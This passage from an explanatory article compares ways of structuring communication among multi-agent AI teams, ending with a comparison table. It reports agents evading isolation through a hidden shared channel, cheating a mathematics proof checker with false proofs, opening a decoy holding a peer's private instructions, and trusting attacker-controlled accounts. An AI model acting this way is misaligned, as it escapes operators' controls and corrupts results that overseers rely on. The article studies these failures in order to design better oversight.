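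Isolation can also fail when agents have a strong reason to get around it. In a July 2026 evaluation, OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but the agents found a shared channel and coordinated through it, as The Indian Express and Anderson describe.

Closed channels are still useful despite these cases. A runtime that rejects direct messages blocks that route and removes the variation caused by the order in which those messages arrive. But an operator who expects the agents to act independently still has to test whether they do, for example by checking whether one agent's behaviour changes when another's does.

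### DeepMind's case for self-policing

Google DeepMind instead concludes from such failures that agents without legitimate channels will create hidden ones. Its paper on the agents that cheated at mathematics, quoted in The Indian Express, therefore recommends that operators offer "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored communication channels" and let the agents help enforce the rules.

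The argument has two further parts. First, open channels help honest agents as well as dishonest ones. In DeepMind's experiment, agents found the false proofs because everyone could see the library, and they warned each other on the same message board. Second, fixing each flaw in the checker starts a race that the cheating agents will probably win, because they are fast and persistent. According to The Next Web, DeepMind instead looks to Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. Ostrom found that successful communities often let members help make the rules and used graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with repeat violations.

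The mathematics team might use graduated sanctions for false proofs. After an agent's first false proof, the runtime would withdraw the proof, reopen the problem and warn the agent. After the second, two peers would have to check the agent's next submissions. After the third, the agent could no longer submit anything.

DeepMind's own experiment supports only part of this argument. It shows that agents can detect cheating and will sometimes object without being told to. One agent confirmed the flaw, declined to use it, reported it and left the simulation. But nobody read the complaints during the run, and the agents had no power to act on them, so the objections didn't stop the cheating. Clark quotes DeepMind's conclusion that such efforts are insufficient "without proper institutional scaffolding". The experiment included no sanctions, so it can't show that sanctions would have worked.

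The result of a vote in this run would probably have depended on which agents were counted. The 38 agents that learned of the shortcut would have voted against the cheating by 24 to 14, if each voted as it had acted. A rule that required a majority of all 100 agents would probably have failed, because 62 of them didn't know there was a problem. At the run's average rate, the group would also have submitted about six more false proofs during a five-minute vote.

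Suspending a proof as soon as one agent objects, until a separate program or a person has checked it, would be faster but would let a dishonest agent block honest proofs with false objections. Agents can also badly misjudge their peers, as Microsoft Research's agents did when they joined in a false accusation and trusted three accounts that one attacker controlled. Such accounts could also give one attacker three votes. Sanctions therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on the agents' opinions, such as the result from a second proof checker without the flaw.

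The claim that legitimate channels make hidden ones unnecessary also hasn't been tested directly. Agents did create channels in the OpenAI evaluation and on the German wiki, but nobody has compared otherwise identical teams with and without an approved channel. Destefanis and Aste's results give some reason to doubt the claim. Their agents could message each other freely, yet in most sealed runs an agent still opened the decoy for a peer's private instructions. A good channel may still reduce agents' need for others.

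Open channels also don't slow the spread of a visible practice. The Next Web argues that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. The agent that found the flaw would probably still have used it, but far fewer agents might have learned the method without the library. An operator could keep the audit and slow the spread by holding each new proof out of the library until it has been checked a second time, while still letting agents report problems immediately.

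### The structures side by side

The table compares enforced and unenforced versions separately. The predictability entries are judgments based on mostly indirect evidence, and the turn counts come from the small teams Kim and colleagues studied.

| Structure | Predictability | Cost | Single point of failure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced coordinator | Fewer coordination failures, but run length varies as much | 3.8 times as many turns as one agent | The coordinator | Moderate: controlled comparison, but few agents and older models |
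| Coordinator by title only | No clear improvement | One sentence in a prompt | None added | Moderate: many repeated runs, but one model and artificial tasks |
| Open messages between peers | Depends heavily on the task, and can differ between collections | 3.6 times as many turns as one agent in scheduled debates | None in the network itself | Moderate: the same two studies |
| Required shared files | Fewer messages, and traffic may grow more steadily with team size | About 42% less text on one task and 10% more on another, with eight agents | The shared storage | Good for the drop in messages, weak for predictability |
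| No channels between agents | No variation from message order, but agents may coordinate through public information | 1.6 times as many turns as one agent, with the lowest success | Whatever combines the answers | Moderate for low success, weak for coordination without messages |
| Self-policing with sanctions | Unknown | Time spent on checks and disputes | Whoever or whatever settles disputes | Weak: agents detected cheating, but nobody tested the sanctions |
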